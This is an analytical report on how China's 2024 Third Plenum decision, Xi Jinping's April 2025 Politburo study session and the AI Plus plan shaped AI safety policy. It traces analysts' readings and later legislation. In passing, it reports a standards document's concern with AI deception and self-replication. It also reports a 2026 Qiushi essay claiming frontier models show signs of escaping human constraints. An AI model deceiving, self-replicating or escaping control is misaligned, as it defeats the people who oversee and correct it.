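# The Chinese Politburo's April 2025 AI study session, the 2024 Third Plenum decision and the AI Plus plan

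## How Party decisions become AI policy, and what the 2024 Third Plenum ordered

China governs artificial intelligence through directives from the Communist Party, plans from the central government, regulations from ministries and technical standards from expert committees. Between July 2024 and August 2025, bodies at four levels of this system issued texts that addressed AI safety. In July 2024, at a meeting known as the Third Plenum, the Party's Central Committee, which has about 200 full members, adopted a programme of reforms that included half a sentence ordering an oversight system for AI safety. In September a standards committee called TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework. On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the 24 people at the top of the Party, held a study session on AI, where General Secretary Xi Jinping asked for systems of risk monitoring, early warning and emergency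 response. In August the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its AI Plus plan, which mainly promotes the use of AI across the economy.

Xi's speech stands out among the four because he seldom talks about AI at any length. A leader's speech can start a policy, speed one up, or endorse work that officials already had under way. To judge which of these the speech did, and which of the four moved policy, readers need some knowledge of what each kind of document can do and what already existed before 25 April.

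### Who issues what, and with what force

A Central Committee decision ranks highest. The Politburo prepares the draft, and Xi introduced the 2024 one on its behalf in *Explanation of the Resolution of the Central Committee*. The decision commits the Party, but it is not a law, and no regulator can fine a company for breaching it. *中共中央关于进一步全面深化改革 推进中国式现代化的决定* (2024), the decision itself, requires Party committees at every level to carry out the reforms and makes major reforms subject to inspection. Those committees sit inside ministries, provincial governments and state-owned firms, so orders to the Party also direct the state.

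Laws come from the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, or its Standing Committee. The Standing Committee's Party group met the day after the plenum to study the decision, according to NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024). Shen Chunyao, who directs the Standing Committee's legislative affairs commission, then described several ways to turn the decision into law. The legislature should promptly pass any law a reform needs, but it can authorise trials first and legislate later if there is little practical experience to draw on. The decision names seven laws for the NPC to enact or amend by 2029, including a private sector promotion law and an environmental code, but none of them is about AI.

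A Politburo study session has no formal force. It consists of an expert's lecture, a discussion and a speech by Xi, and the public sees only an official summary. An anonymous author on ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, describes the sessions as a way to settle and broadcast the leader's view of a subject, and only sometimes as a sign of action to come. Officials do cite the sessions later. For example, the industry ministry's 2021 guidance on blockchain quoted from a 2019 session. This is weak evidence that the session led to the guidance, because the two were two years apart and officials have good reason to quote Xi in support of what they already planned to do.

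State Council opinions, such as the AI Plus plan, set out what ministries and provinces should work on. They are not laws either, and the rules that bind AI companies are mostly lower-level regulations from ministries and agencies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet and of AI, has led three sets of these regulations, on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. Seven authorities jointly issued the interim rules on generative AI in 2023, according to China Daily's *Rise of AI presents dual challenges on security front* (2024).

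TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the CAC and turns its policies into instructions that engineers can follow. Its AI Safety Governance Framework is not binding, and the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, called it a roadmap, or even a wishlist. Other TC260 documents have more practical force than their formal status suggests. Developers must assess the safety of their generative AI services when they register them with the CAC, and *AI Policy in China* (Ng 2024) explains that these self-assessments largely follow a TC260 technical document from February 2024. The Central Committee can commit the whole state in a dozen characters, but it leaves the technical details to bodies such as TC260, which writes the test companies have to pass even though it has no power to punish them.

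### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety (protection against accidents) and security (protection against deliberate harm). In English, "AI safety" has come to suggest worries about powerful systems that escape control or help people build weapons. A Chinese official who talks about AI *anquan* may mean that, but may equally mean protecting a model against hackers or removing politically sensitive text from its answers. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, wrote "safety/security" wherever the context did not show which was meant. He also noted that senior leaders had for years promised AI that was *anquan*, reliable and controllable, in settings where they seemed to mean national security and sovereign control.

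Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security" for *anquan*, and their choices differ. The official English version of the plenum decision refers to AI "safety", while the state-run Global Times used "security" for the same clause. *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*, by Zhang and Li (2025) of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, also uses "security" in its English title. Within the paragraph of the decision that contains the clause, the official translators used "safety" for food, drugs and workplaces, "security" for the public and computer networks, and both words for biology. An English reader who sees "AI safety" in a Chinese policy document is therefore relying on the translator's judgement and needs the surrounding text to check it.

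### The two clauses

The Central Committee adopted the decision on 18 July 2024, and the Party published it on 21 July. It is about 50 pages long and contains about 300 reform measures, all due by 2029. Bit Wise, in *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, found four mentions of AI in the decision. One lists AI among the strategic industries to promote, alongside aviation and quantum technology. Another makes it a field for international cooperation under the Belt and Road programme. The other two, in separate chapters, concern control.

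In Chapter X, on culture, item 40 covers the governance of cyberspace, including online content, public opinion and the protection of minors. There the CPC Central Committee promised to "improve the mechanisms for developing and managing generative artificial intelligence". In Chapter XIII, on national security, item 51 covers public security, including disaster relief and emergency command, workplace accidents, food and drugs, and biological hazards. At the end of that item, the Committee promised to strengthen cybersecurity and "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The Chinese phrase, 建立人工智能安全监管制度, is more direct, and Sheehan translates it as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system."

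From this placement Sheehan concluded that the drafters had in mind large-scale threats to public safety, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics. He was confident that they did not mean the content that chatbots produce, since the decision handles that elsewhere. The second conclusion is firmer, because the Central Committee is unlikely to have meant the same thing by two clauses in separate chapters. The placement is weaker evidence for the first, because the nearest item, in the same sentence, is cybersecurity, and a reader who considered only that item could take the clause to be about attacks on AI systems.

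The Committee also chose different verbs. It wanted to *improve* (完善) the management of generative AI, which the CAC had already been regulating for a year, and to *establish* (建立) supervision of AI safety, which suggests it thought no such system existed yet. Xi had reportedly told the drafters to leave out measures that the central authorities were already carrying out, so the inclusion of AI safety supervision also suggests that it was new. This is only weak evidence, because NPC Observer found that the drafters did not always follow his instruction.

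Another detail in item 51 is relevant to what the 2025 session added. In July 2024, in the sentence before the AI clause, the Committee asked for "monitoring, early warning, and risk prevention and control" against biological hazards. Xi's request for AI nine months later used much the same vocabulary, which was standard in emergency management.

The clause does not name a supervising agency, give anyone the power to inspect a model or halt its release, or list the risks. Item 60 of the decision defers such matters for all 300 measures to departments and regions, which are to set tasks and timelines and designate who is responsible. Choosing who is responsible for AI would be more than a formality because, as Sheehan points out, several parts of the Chinese state were competing to lead on AI governance.

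### How officials explained it

Party bodies publish study guides after a plenum to help officials interpret the decision, but these guides only partly filled the gaps. According to Sheehan's summary, the official explainer published with the decision mentioned AI's risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but did not explicitly mention the dangers of the most advanced systems. A follow-up article in the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, came closer to addressing these dangers. It called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose large models safe and controllable.

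Ng, who works at Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety social enterprise, found more in the official study materials, which Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee edited. She reported that the materials stress forward-looking prevention, group AI with biological security and natural disasters, and refer approvingly to the European Union's AI legislation, the international AI safety summits and some American standards. These concerns go beyond jobs and privacy, but the materials still don't specify what regulators should test for.

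Another guide, *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, came from two publishing houses, one under the Party's propaganda department and one under its personnel department. CSIS Interpret: China has translated part of it. An answer about "new productive forces" names AI as one of the technologies that will raise output.

Zhuang Rongwen, the director of the CAC, was the official best placed to act, and he discussed the plenum with Xinhua, the state news agency, on 12 August 2024. Xinhua's *China sees dynamic generative AI services with 190 models in use* (2024) connected his remarks to the clause on generative AI and omitted the oversight clause. The risks he named were leaks of personal data, false information and infringement of intellectual property. He promised better legislation, but also a smoother registration procedure and lower compliance costs for companies. These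 remarks fit Chapter X much better than Chapter XIII, because Zhuang was describing how his agency would continue to regulate chatbots, more lightly where it could.

Concordia AI's summary of the interview in *AI Safety in China #17* includes one item that does not fit that description, a plan to develop standards for safety testing and emergency response. The CAC was therefore planning standards for AI emergency response within a month of the plenum, eight months before Xi raised the subject at the Politburo.

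### What existed by April 2025

In August 2024, Sheehan suggested watching for a Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had founded to test advanced models. In February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions announced a rough equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its founding members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, state-backed laboratories such as the Shanghai AI Lab, and two think tanks with government ties. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who has advised the government on AI for years, presented it as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes.

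CnAISDA, however, is a network of existing bodies and has no regulatory powers. It claimed government backing, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) noted that no government representative had yet endorsed it in public, and that its role inside China and its capacity to test models were unclear. Papers it circulated in Paris did include the aim of setting early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic risks. The ChinaTalk author, writing within days of the April session, thought it looked mostly like a talk shop for dealing with foreigners, and judged that apart from it the plenum's clause had "yet to bear any substantive fruit".

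Nine months after the plenum, China had no AI supervision system, if that means an agency with a duty to check AI for large-scale dangers to the public and the power to act on what it finds. In March 2025, the NPC's Standing Committee committed only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI. In their January 2025 article, Zhang and Li were still explaining why a supervision system was necessary and how one might be built.

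China did supervise AI strictly in other ways, but most of those rules predate the plenum and serve other purposes. The standard that governs companies' self-assessments, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, names more than 30 risks, from algorithmic bias to wrong answers about China's political system. According to Ng, the February 2024 document also advised developers to watch for deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons, but included no method of testing for any of them. She thought regulators could add such tests to the registration process if they became worried enough. That would probably be the quickest way to turn the plenum's clause into specific requirements, since the forms, the deadlines and the agency already exist.

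What the ChinaTalk verdict passes over is the preparatory work, of which there was a good deal by April 2025. Concordia AI recorded most of it:

- In December 2024, 17 companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei among them, signed voluntary commitments to fund safety teams and test their models. A think tank under the industry ministry then asked them to report by mid-March on what they had done.
- In January 2025 TC260 released a draft map of 24 current and future standards, with new ones planned on loss of control and on risk assessment.
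- In March a committee under the industry ministry published its own draft plan for safety standards, most of them two to three years off.

None of this required companies to do anything new, and some of it might have happened without the plenum. Shanghai's city government, for instance, set up its AI safety laboratory on 8 July 2024, ten days before the Central Committee adopted the decision.

On 25 February 2025 the government released a revised National Emergency Response Plan, the first since 2005, which listed AI safety among the risks that need monitoring, along with animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Three days later, at a Politburo study session on public safety, Xi grouped AI with disasters, food, drugs and cybersecurity, as the plenum had, and called for prevention in advance. Concordia AI read both steps as evidence that the plenum's directive was being incorporated into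 emergency planning. They fall well short of a supervision system, but they show that the government was already treating AI as a risk to monitor two months before the Politburo met to study it.

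## The April 2025 study session: what Xi said and how analysts read it

The Politburo held its second study session on AI on 25 April 2025. The official topic was "strengthening the development and regulation" of AI. The first session had taken place on 31 October 2018, a year after the government published a plan for developing the technology up to 2030. Between the two sessions, OpenAI released ChatGPT, the United States imposed controls on chip exports to China, and the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released several strong models in the winter before the second session. The list of this Politburo's sessions on People's Daily Online shows no other on AI up to April 2026.

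### The lecture and the lecturer

A session lasts about two hours, but the preparation takes months. According to ChinaTalk's anonymous author, Party officials choose an expert and work with them until the lecture matches the leader's priorities, sometimes holding three dress rehearsals. A professor who lectured in 2013 said he needed more than three months. Three months before the April 2025 session was January, when DeepSeek had just caught the leadership's attention, and the author thinks DeepSeek is the obvious reason for the session. The dates fit, but there is no more direct evidence. The long preparation also limits how much a session can start, because many of the officials concerned probably know what Xi will say well before he speaks.

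The lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University and its president from 2003 to 2014. He works on computer vision and pattern recognition, and more recently on robots and industrial automation. Concordia AI noted in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that he has rarely discussed large models in public. ChinaTalk argues that organisers pick lecturers who will present what Xi expects, and that Zheng suits a leadership that wants AI in factories and machines. Zheng has also called AI a double-edged sword. Gao Wen, who gave the 2018 lecture, co-wrote a paper in 2021 on the security risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. Because the paper came after the lecture, it is weak evidence of what Gao told the Politburo.

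The Party has not released Zheng's lecture, his policy suggestions or the discussion. The public record of Xi's speech is a one-page summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). A website run by the Party's propaganda department used the same wording as the summary when it quoted the speech in July 2026.

Such summaries can leave out important things. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* (2026), Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies reports that Xi warned about losing control of future technologies at a study session in January 2026. On this point, the official summary of that session, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, contains only a request to "guard against related risks". Arcesati presumably drew on the full speech, which Qiushi (2026),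 the Party's theory journal, published in June. The absence of a subject from the April 2025 readout is therefore poor evidence that Xi did not raise it.

### From chips to the Global South

Xinhua reported Xi's speech in six paragraphs, only one of which is about risk. They follow his general instruction that China should use its "new whole-of-nation system", in which the state organises and funds research while companies do much of the work. He also said China should develop AI through self-reliance, with applications in mind, and in a "beneficial, safe, and fair" direction.

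Xi then said that China's AI had made a great leap but still had weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies. The sentence about weaknesses is in the Chinese text that accompanies CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, but not in CSET's widely used translation. Xi also asked officials to improve how China regulates AI.

To make China more self-reliant, Xi wanted researchers to concentrate on high-end chips and foundational software, and to build a hardware and software base for AI under China's own control. He also wanted AI to change how scientists do research. On applications, he listed China's advantages as plentiful data, a complete industrial system, many places to use AI and a huge market. Companies were to lead innovation together with universities and research institutes, while the state planned computing infrastructure and opened up more data.

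Xi next turned to policy support and named specific tools: intellectual property rules, taxes, government procurement, access to public facilities and finance. He asked for AI education at every stage of schooling and better career support for researchers. The fifth paragraph covers risk. In the last, Xi called AI a potential "international public good", promised to help developing countries build their technical abilities, and asked for a global governance framework soon.

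### Two sentences on risk

The first of the two sentences in the risk paragraph contrasts unprecedented opportunities with unprecedented risks and challenges. The Chinese uses slightly different words for "unprecedented", calling the opportunities 前所未有 (never existing before) and the risks and challenges 前所未遇 (never encountered before). Xi did not name any of these risks, at least in Xinhua's summary.

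In the second sentence, Xi told officials to grasp the "trends and laws" of AI development, where "laws" (规律) means regularities, as in the laws of physics. He also told them to hurry to draft and improve laws and regulations, policies, norms for applications and ethical guidelines. He did not ask for a single comprehensive AI law.

Xi then called for systems for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response (构建技术监测、风险预警、应急响应体系). In emergency management these are successive steps: watching for signs of trouble, alerting the people who have to act, and containing the damage. For AI, monitoring could mean testing new models for dangerous abilities or collecting accident reports from the companies that use them. The term 技术监测 is ambiguous. It can mean monitoring *of* technology or monitoring *by* technical means, and translators have written both "technology monitoring" and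 "technical monitoring". Xi did not say who should build these systems, what should set off a warning, or whether anyone could order a company to withdraw a model.

All this is meant to keep AI 安全、可靠、可控, usually translated as "safe, reliable and controllable". Xi uses 可控 ("controllable") in more than one sense. In the paragraph on chips, 自主可控 means free of dependence on foreign suppliers. In the paragraph on risk, he could have meant that people should be able to control what an AI system does, that the state should be able to control the industry, or both.

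### What was new

The phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" was the oldest part of the paragraph, having appeared in the readout of the 2018 session. Ten days before the 2025 session, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, used much the same slogan in a *Qiushi* essay that described AI's growth as "explosive".

Xi called AI's risks "unprecedented." Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou, both of Concordia AI, wrote in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* (2025) that China's leaders had never before described the risks that way, and they took it as a sign of greater concern. It is a modest sign, because Xi used nearly the same word to praise AI's opportunities.

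The monitoring phrase was also new, and much more specific than the plenum's clause. But officials had already proposed similar mechanisms, which Wagner and Zhou found in the New Generation AI Ethics Guidelines of 2021 and the February 2025 revision of the National Emergency Response Plan. The CAC had also been planning standards for AI emergency response since August 2024. Xi added his own authority and a short formula that officials could quote.

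ChinaTalk suspected another source because the wording seemed similar to that of the China AI Safety and Development Association's Paris papers, which include early-warning thresholds. It concluded that top leaders were listening to safety-minded experts such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan. Emergency management is the more likely origin, given the plenum's wording on biological hazards. But the two explanations may overlap, since Xue lectured the Politburo on emergency management in 2019.

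Wagner and Zhou were also struck that safety got a whole paragraph, when documents at this level often give it a sentence or two. The safety paragraph is only two sentences long, so the change is more in prominence than in length.

Outside the risk paragraph, Xi also wanted to *improve* the regulation of AI, whereas the Central Committee had wanted to *establish* supervision of AI safety. He was probably referring to AI regulation as a whole, most of which already existed in the CAC's rules. The plenum's phrase does not appear in the readout, so the text does not directly support the idea that Xi was following up on an unfinished order, although the monitoring systems would have partly fulfilled it.

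### How analysts read it

DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, collected comments from eight specialists within about a week of the session. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, was the most hopeful about safety. He called the speech Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to date, and thought that such concrete instructions meant regulation was imminent. He also thought the speech gave credibility to the China AI Safety and Development Association.

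Singer bases part of his case on the phrase "public good", which he traced to a statement that Chinese and foreign scientists issued in Venice in 2024. ChinaTalk noted the same resemblance but pointed out that the scientists had called AI *safety* a global public good, because everyone gains when someone reduces the danger. Xi applied the phrase to AI itself, in a passage about sharing technology with poorer countries. He also said "international" where the scientists had said "global", a difference missing from Xinhua's English report. Singer's inference from Xi's instructions is stronger, since "speed up" is a clear enough order, but Xi gave no deadline.

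Wagner and Zhou concluded that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" China's policy on AI safety, mainly because the standards bodies already had detailed work plans and it was unclear whether a signal from Xi would speed up their work. They left open what the unnamed risks were. Existing rules dealt mostly with political content, privacy and bias, but some Chinese security experts had begun to write about threats to human survival. In February 2025, for example, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University argued in a journal run by the *People's Daily* that such threats belonged on the national security agenda. Wagner and Zhou thought it plausible that the Politburo had discussed the most advanced systems, but could not confirm it.

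Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed since 2018. Xi acknowledged the technology's rapid progress, but the readout does not mention large language models, reasoning models, agents or AGI, and Zheng came from an older branch of the field. Toner thought the leadership knew about these developments, because regulators were writing rules for generative AI. She suggested that it did not want to make them central, at least in public. The January 2026 session shows that it is risky to draw conclusions from what a readout omits. There is also some evidence against Toner's reading. AI Safety in China reported that on 29 April, four days after the session, Xi visited a Shanghai start-up centre that specialises in large models.

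Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, and Paul Triolo of the Asia Society thought the speech was mainly about subjects other than safety. Loke thought it confirmed that China means to compete with the United States by getting AI into use across the economy, and does not see the contest as a race to AGI. Triolo concentrated on the chip paragraph. He read it as a response to American export controls and to Chinese leaders' sense that falling behind would threaten the country's survival. The share of the readout given to each subject supports both readings. Neither rules out new safety rules, however, and Singer also accepted that adoption and self-reliance were the core of the strategy.

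ChinaTalk describes study sessions as "moments of crystallization" more often than turning points. On this reading, the language about risk is evidence of what leaders already thought, and what they do next will show how serious they are.

Apart from Singer's, these readings contain few explicit forecasts. Each still implies something about what should have happened after April 2025.

| Reading | If it is right | What would count against it |
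|---|---|---|
| Singer: regulation is imminent | New binding rules on AI risks appear within months | A year passes with only the rules that officials were already drafting |
| Wagner and Zhou: existing policy, amplified | Standards appear on the timetables set before the session, with Xi's phrases added | Agencies start work that no earlier plan contained, or finish much sooner than planned |
| Toner: continuity | Top leaders keep speaking of AI in general terms and leave large models to the agencies | Xi starts to talk about specific systems or the dangers of advanced AI |
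| Loke and Triolo: adoption and self-reliance first | The next major plan has targets for using AI or making chips, and only general language on safety | The plan gives safety targets and deadlines of its own |
| ChinaTalk: crystallisation | Xi's phrases spread through later documents while policy keeps its direction | Policy changes course, and officials trace the change to the session |

### What Xi and *Qiushi* added in 2026

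The phrases spread, starting with the government's global action plan of July 2025, which uses both "international public good" and "unprecedented" (Xinhua, *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Xi returned to the subject at length on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. This time the government published the whole speech.

Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, again asked for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The Chinese phrase for monitoring is identical to the one he used in 2025. He was instructing Chinese officials then, but in 2026 he was telling other countries what all of them should build. In a separate passage about China's own record, he mentioned laws, policies, norms and ethical principles, but no monitoring or warning systems.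 He may have left them out for brevity, though a finished system would have been an obvious achievement to mention.

Other parts of the speech went further than the 2025 readout. Xi spoke of "inherent and secondary risks", distinguishing dangers that come from the technology itself from those that follow from its use. He wanted AI to remain "always under human control". Premier Li Qiang had made the same point at the conference a year earlier, according to AI Safety in China's *World AI Conference Recap*. Near the end, Xi called for constant work to "forestall loss of control".

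Arcesati believes this was the first time Xi had used that expression about AI specifically. Chinese officials use "control" for political control, cybersecurity and independence from foreign technology, so she did not think it was clear that Xi shared the worry of many AI safety researchers that a system might pursue goals its makers never intended. She took the mention of inherent risks as one hint that he might share it.

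Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the same DigiChina forum, saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" in the speech and attributed it to the progress of Chinese models. In her view, the dangers of the most advanced systems seemed distant while Chinese models lagged, but those models were now close to the frontier. If she is right, the 2026 speech is a poor guide to Xi's thinking in April 2025, because Chinese models had not yet come that close. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, another contributor, expected more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish, which is close to what Singer had expected fifteen months earlier. On 30 July, less than two weeks after the speech, the Politburo asked officials to improve the "AI governance system" and, in the same sentence, to press on with AI Plus, the *People's Daily*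 reported.

The bluntest statement came in an essay that *Qiushi* published on 16 November 2026 under the byline Qing Yuan. The essay named the sort of dangers that the 2025 readout leaves out, such as forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power networks, and military systems that could escalate a conflict by mistake. More alarming still, it said, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warned that during an "intelligence explosion", when AI improves very rapidly, they might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website republished the passage on 27 November in an extract titled "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"

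The essay appeared in a theory journal, so it does not bind any ministry, and it is mainly about diplomacy. Qing Yuan cited the dangers of AI to argue that no country can manage it alone, and blamed unnamed states for export controls and exclusive clubs. The proposed remedies are much milder than the warning. Qing Yuan repeated Xi's July sentence on monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and added a call for red lines without saying where they should lie. Qing Yuan also advised governments to start by cooperating on less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief.

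## The August 2025 AI Plus plan: adoption targets, one safety clause and promised laws

The State Council published its AI Plus plan on 26 August 2025, four months after the session, but Premier Li Qiang had announced the initiative in March 2024 in the Government Work Report, the premier's annual speech on the government's tasks. He mentioned it again in March 2025, seven weeks before the Politburo met, and promised support for large models and for smart cars, phones, computers and robots. The name is a variation on Internet Plus, a 2015 policy for moving shops, taxis and other services online. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, notes that AI was only the eleventh item in that plan.

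The session therefore cannot have started AI Plus, but it could have changed the plan's contents. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the State Council approved the text on 31 July. That was 14 weeks after Xi's speech, which is enough time to revise a draft but probably too little to write one and clear it with the ministries concerned.

### Six fields and two numbers

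The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) names six fields in which China should use more AI: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The proposals range from crop breeding to companionship for the elderly. The plan also has eight supporting items, on models, data, computing power, the conditions for building applications, open-source software, talent, policy and law, and safety. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, coordinates the effort, while ministries and regions adapt it to their own circumstances.

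Much of the plan's public safety material is about how the State Council wants to use AI in workplace inspections, disaster warnings, policing and rescue. Item 14, part of item 13 and a sentence under global cooperation cover the risks that AI itself creates.

The plan's two numerical targets are for the adoption rate of "new generation smart terminal devices" and intelligent agents (software that carries out tasks for its user) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The State Council did not define the rate. The Chinese term, 应用普及率, could mean the share of people, households, companies or devices sold. CSET's translators rendered it as "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030. The Chinese list of what counts also ends with 等 ("and so on"), which their translation leaves out.

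How ambitious the target is depends heavily on the definition. Elsewhere in the plan, the State Council lists AI phones, connected cars and wearables as examples of new-generation devices. If owning one of these is enough, people replacing their old phones will account for most of the progress towards the target. If the rate measures how many companies use agents, 70% by 2027 is very ambitious. Geopolitechs took the target to mean that AI products would become daily necessities for over 70% of people in China, a natural reading that nothing in the plan confirms.

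No national figure for this rate seems to have appeared since. The nearest official number is from August 2026, when the industry ministry said that more than 30% of larger manufacturers use AI. The state broadcaster CCTV called this a 普及率, the term used in the plan, but the figure counts companies in one sector. Xinhua described the same firms as having AI "coverage", which could mean anything from one pilot project to a whole production line.

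Local governments have copied the targets without solving the problem of how to measure progress. In December 2025 Chongqing promised in its AI Plus plan to pass 70% by 2026 and 80% by 2027, ahead of the national schedule. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), its five-year AI plan, repeats the national goal of 90% by 2030 but shows only a dash for the 2025 level, so the city had set a target for the end of 2026 without publishing its starting point. The city also promised to set up a system for monitoring AI indicators in line with national arrangements, so the central government was probably still deciding what to count.

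Chongqing classes its adoption target as "anticipatory", an expectation that officials work towards. Only two of the 13 targets in the same table are binding, and both concern content. Illegal information may make up at most 5% of training data, and at least 90% of what models generate must pass inspection. Both thresholds are similar to those in TC260's February 2024 document for generative AI services, so even the city's binding safety targets draw more on existing censorship rules than on anything Xi said in April 2025.

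Plans for individual sectors followed. The NDRC and the National Energy Administration issued one for energy in early September 2025, so soon after the national plan that they must have drafted the two in parallel. Eight bodies, including the CAC and the NDRC, then signed *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) from MIIT, the industry ministry. The document's goals, in CSET's translation, include selecting 1,000 benchmark companies and "comprehensively" improving safety and security governance, though the governance goal has no numerical target.

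### What the plan shares with Xi's speech

Several passages of the AI Plus plan match the readout of the April session closely, and others depart from it.

| Subject | Xi's speech, April 2025 | AI Plus plan, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China's advantages | Plentiful data, a complete industrial system, many places to use AI, a huge market | The first three, in the same order |
| Schools | AI education at every stage | The same (item 12) |
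| Chips and software | Concentrate on both, and build a base under China's own control | Support for both (item 9), without the language of self-reliance |
| Laws | Hurry to draft and improve laws, policies, norms and ethical guidelines | "Refine" laws and ethics codes and "advance" legislation (item 13) |
| Monitoring | Build systems for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response | "Establish and improve" the same three systems (item 14) |
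| "Safe, reliable and controllable" | The purpose of the laws and monitoring systems | Appears under global cooperation |
| "International public good" | What AI could become | How China should treat AI |
| Risks | "Unprecedented", but unnamed | Opaque "black-box" models, false answers and algorithmic bias |

The monitoring sentence lists the same three systems as Xi's, under the same names and in the same order, so the drafters must have worked from the readout or from a text it was based on. They also added the words "artificial intelligence" in front, which makes monitoring *of* AI the more natural reading of a phrase that Xi had left ambiguous.

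This shared wording shows that an approved formula reached the people who wrote the plan. Chinese officials routinely reuse such formulas. Chongqing's AI Plus plan clearly adapts the national list of advantages, praising the city's own data, industry and applications and adding its computing power. That is no reason to think Chongqing's AI programme came from the Politburo session.

The speech and the plan may also have a common origin. During the months of preparation for a session, officials who supply material for the speech can also be drafting a plan on the same subject. The NDRC or another agency could have included the monitoring systems in a draft before April, in which case Xi was announcing policy that was already being drafted. No public document shows whether this happened.

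The differences between the plan and the speech are better evidence. If the drafters had built the plan around the speech, self-reliance in chips should have been prominent, since it took up far more of the readout than safety did. The plan doesn't mention it, perhaps because other policies cover it. Nor does the plan mention "unprecedented" risks. The three risks named in item 14 are faults of ordinary AI products, very different from the epidemics and industrial accidents that the Third Plenum had listed alongside AI safety.

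Item 14 also gives nearly the same instruction twice. The State Council first asks for stronger "forward-looking assessment, monitoring, and handling", and in the next sentence it asks for the three systems. It looks as though someone added Xi's formula to a draft that already had a safety item. This is a guess, but it fits the dates. If it is right, the session contributed about one sentence to the plan.

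That sentence names no agency and sets no deadline, and officials have been slow to report results. In August 2026, Xin Guobin, a vice-minister of industry, told reporters that his ministry would carry out AI risk monitoring, share information and handle reported problems. He also mentioned a database of security flaws in AI products. The monitoring was still mostly a plan, sixteen months after Xi's speech. Chongqing's plans are more specific than the State Council's. By 2030, the city intends to monitor what models can do, explore limits on the behaviour of highly autonomous agents, and build an emergency cut-off into its network security system.

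### The promise of a law

In item 13 the State Council promised to advance legislation "related to the healthy development of AI". It had used almost the same phrase in its legislative plan of May 2025, published within weeks of the Politburo session. Its plans for 2023 and 2024 had listed a draft AI Law among the bills it was preparing to send to the NPC's Standing Committee, but in 2025 it dropped that bill and made only this general promise. Xi had not asked for a single comprehensive law, so the State Council was not contradicting him, though it is hard to argue that his speech sped one up.

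In October 2025 the Central Committee adopted its proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The proposals call for full implementation of AI Plus and for better AI laws and regulations, policies, application norms and ethical guidelines. Xi listed the same four items in the same order in April, but that sentence of the proposals leaves out the monitoring systems he also called for.

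Five days later the Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law and added an article on AI, in force since 1 January 2026. The CAC's draft amendment of March 2025, which dealt mainly with penalties, had no such article. The new article commits the state to support AI research, build up training data and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen "risk monitoring and assessment" and "safety supervision" (安全监管). "Safety supervision" is the plenum's term, and "risk monitoring and assessment" is close to Xi's wording. The April session may have prompted the article, but the Five-Year Plan proposals are at least as likely to have done so, because they came just before it.

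All of these are commitments by the state, so a company can't breach the article until regulators write binding rules. The article does not require a developer to test a model, report an accident or delay a release, and it names no regulator and sets no penalty. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Legal Daily that the article provides a solid legal basis for keeping AI trustworthy and controllable. That is fair if he means that regulators can cite it when they write those rules.

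A comprehensive law returned to the agenda in 2026. In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on AI legislation. On 11 May the State Council published a legislative plan that called for speeding up "comprehensive" legislation on AI's healthy development, along with rules on data, computing power, algorithms and supply-chain security. The Standing Committee was more cautious in its plan of the same day. It asked the relevant bodies to proceed with research and drafting, and said it would schedule a review if circumstances allowed.

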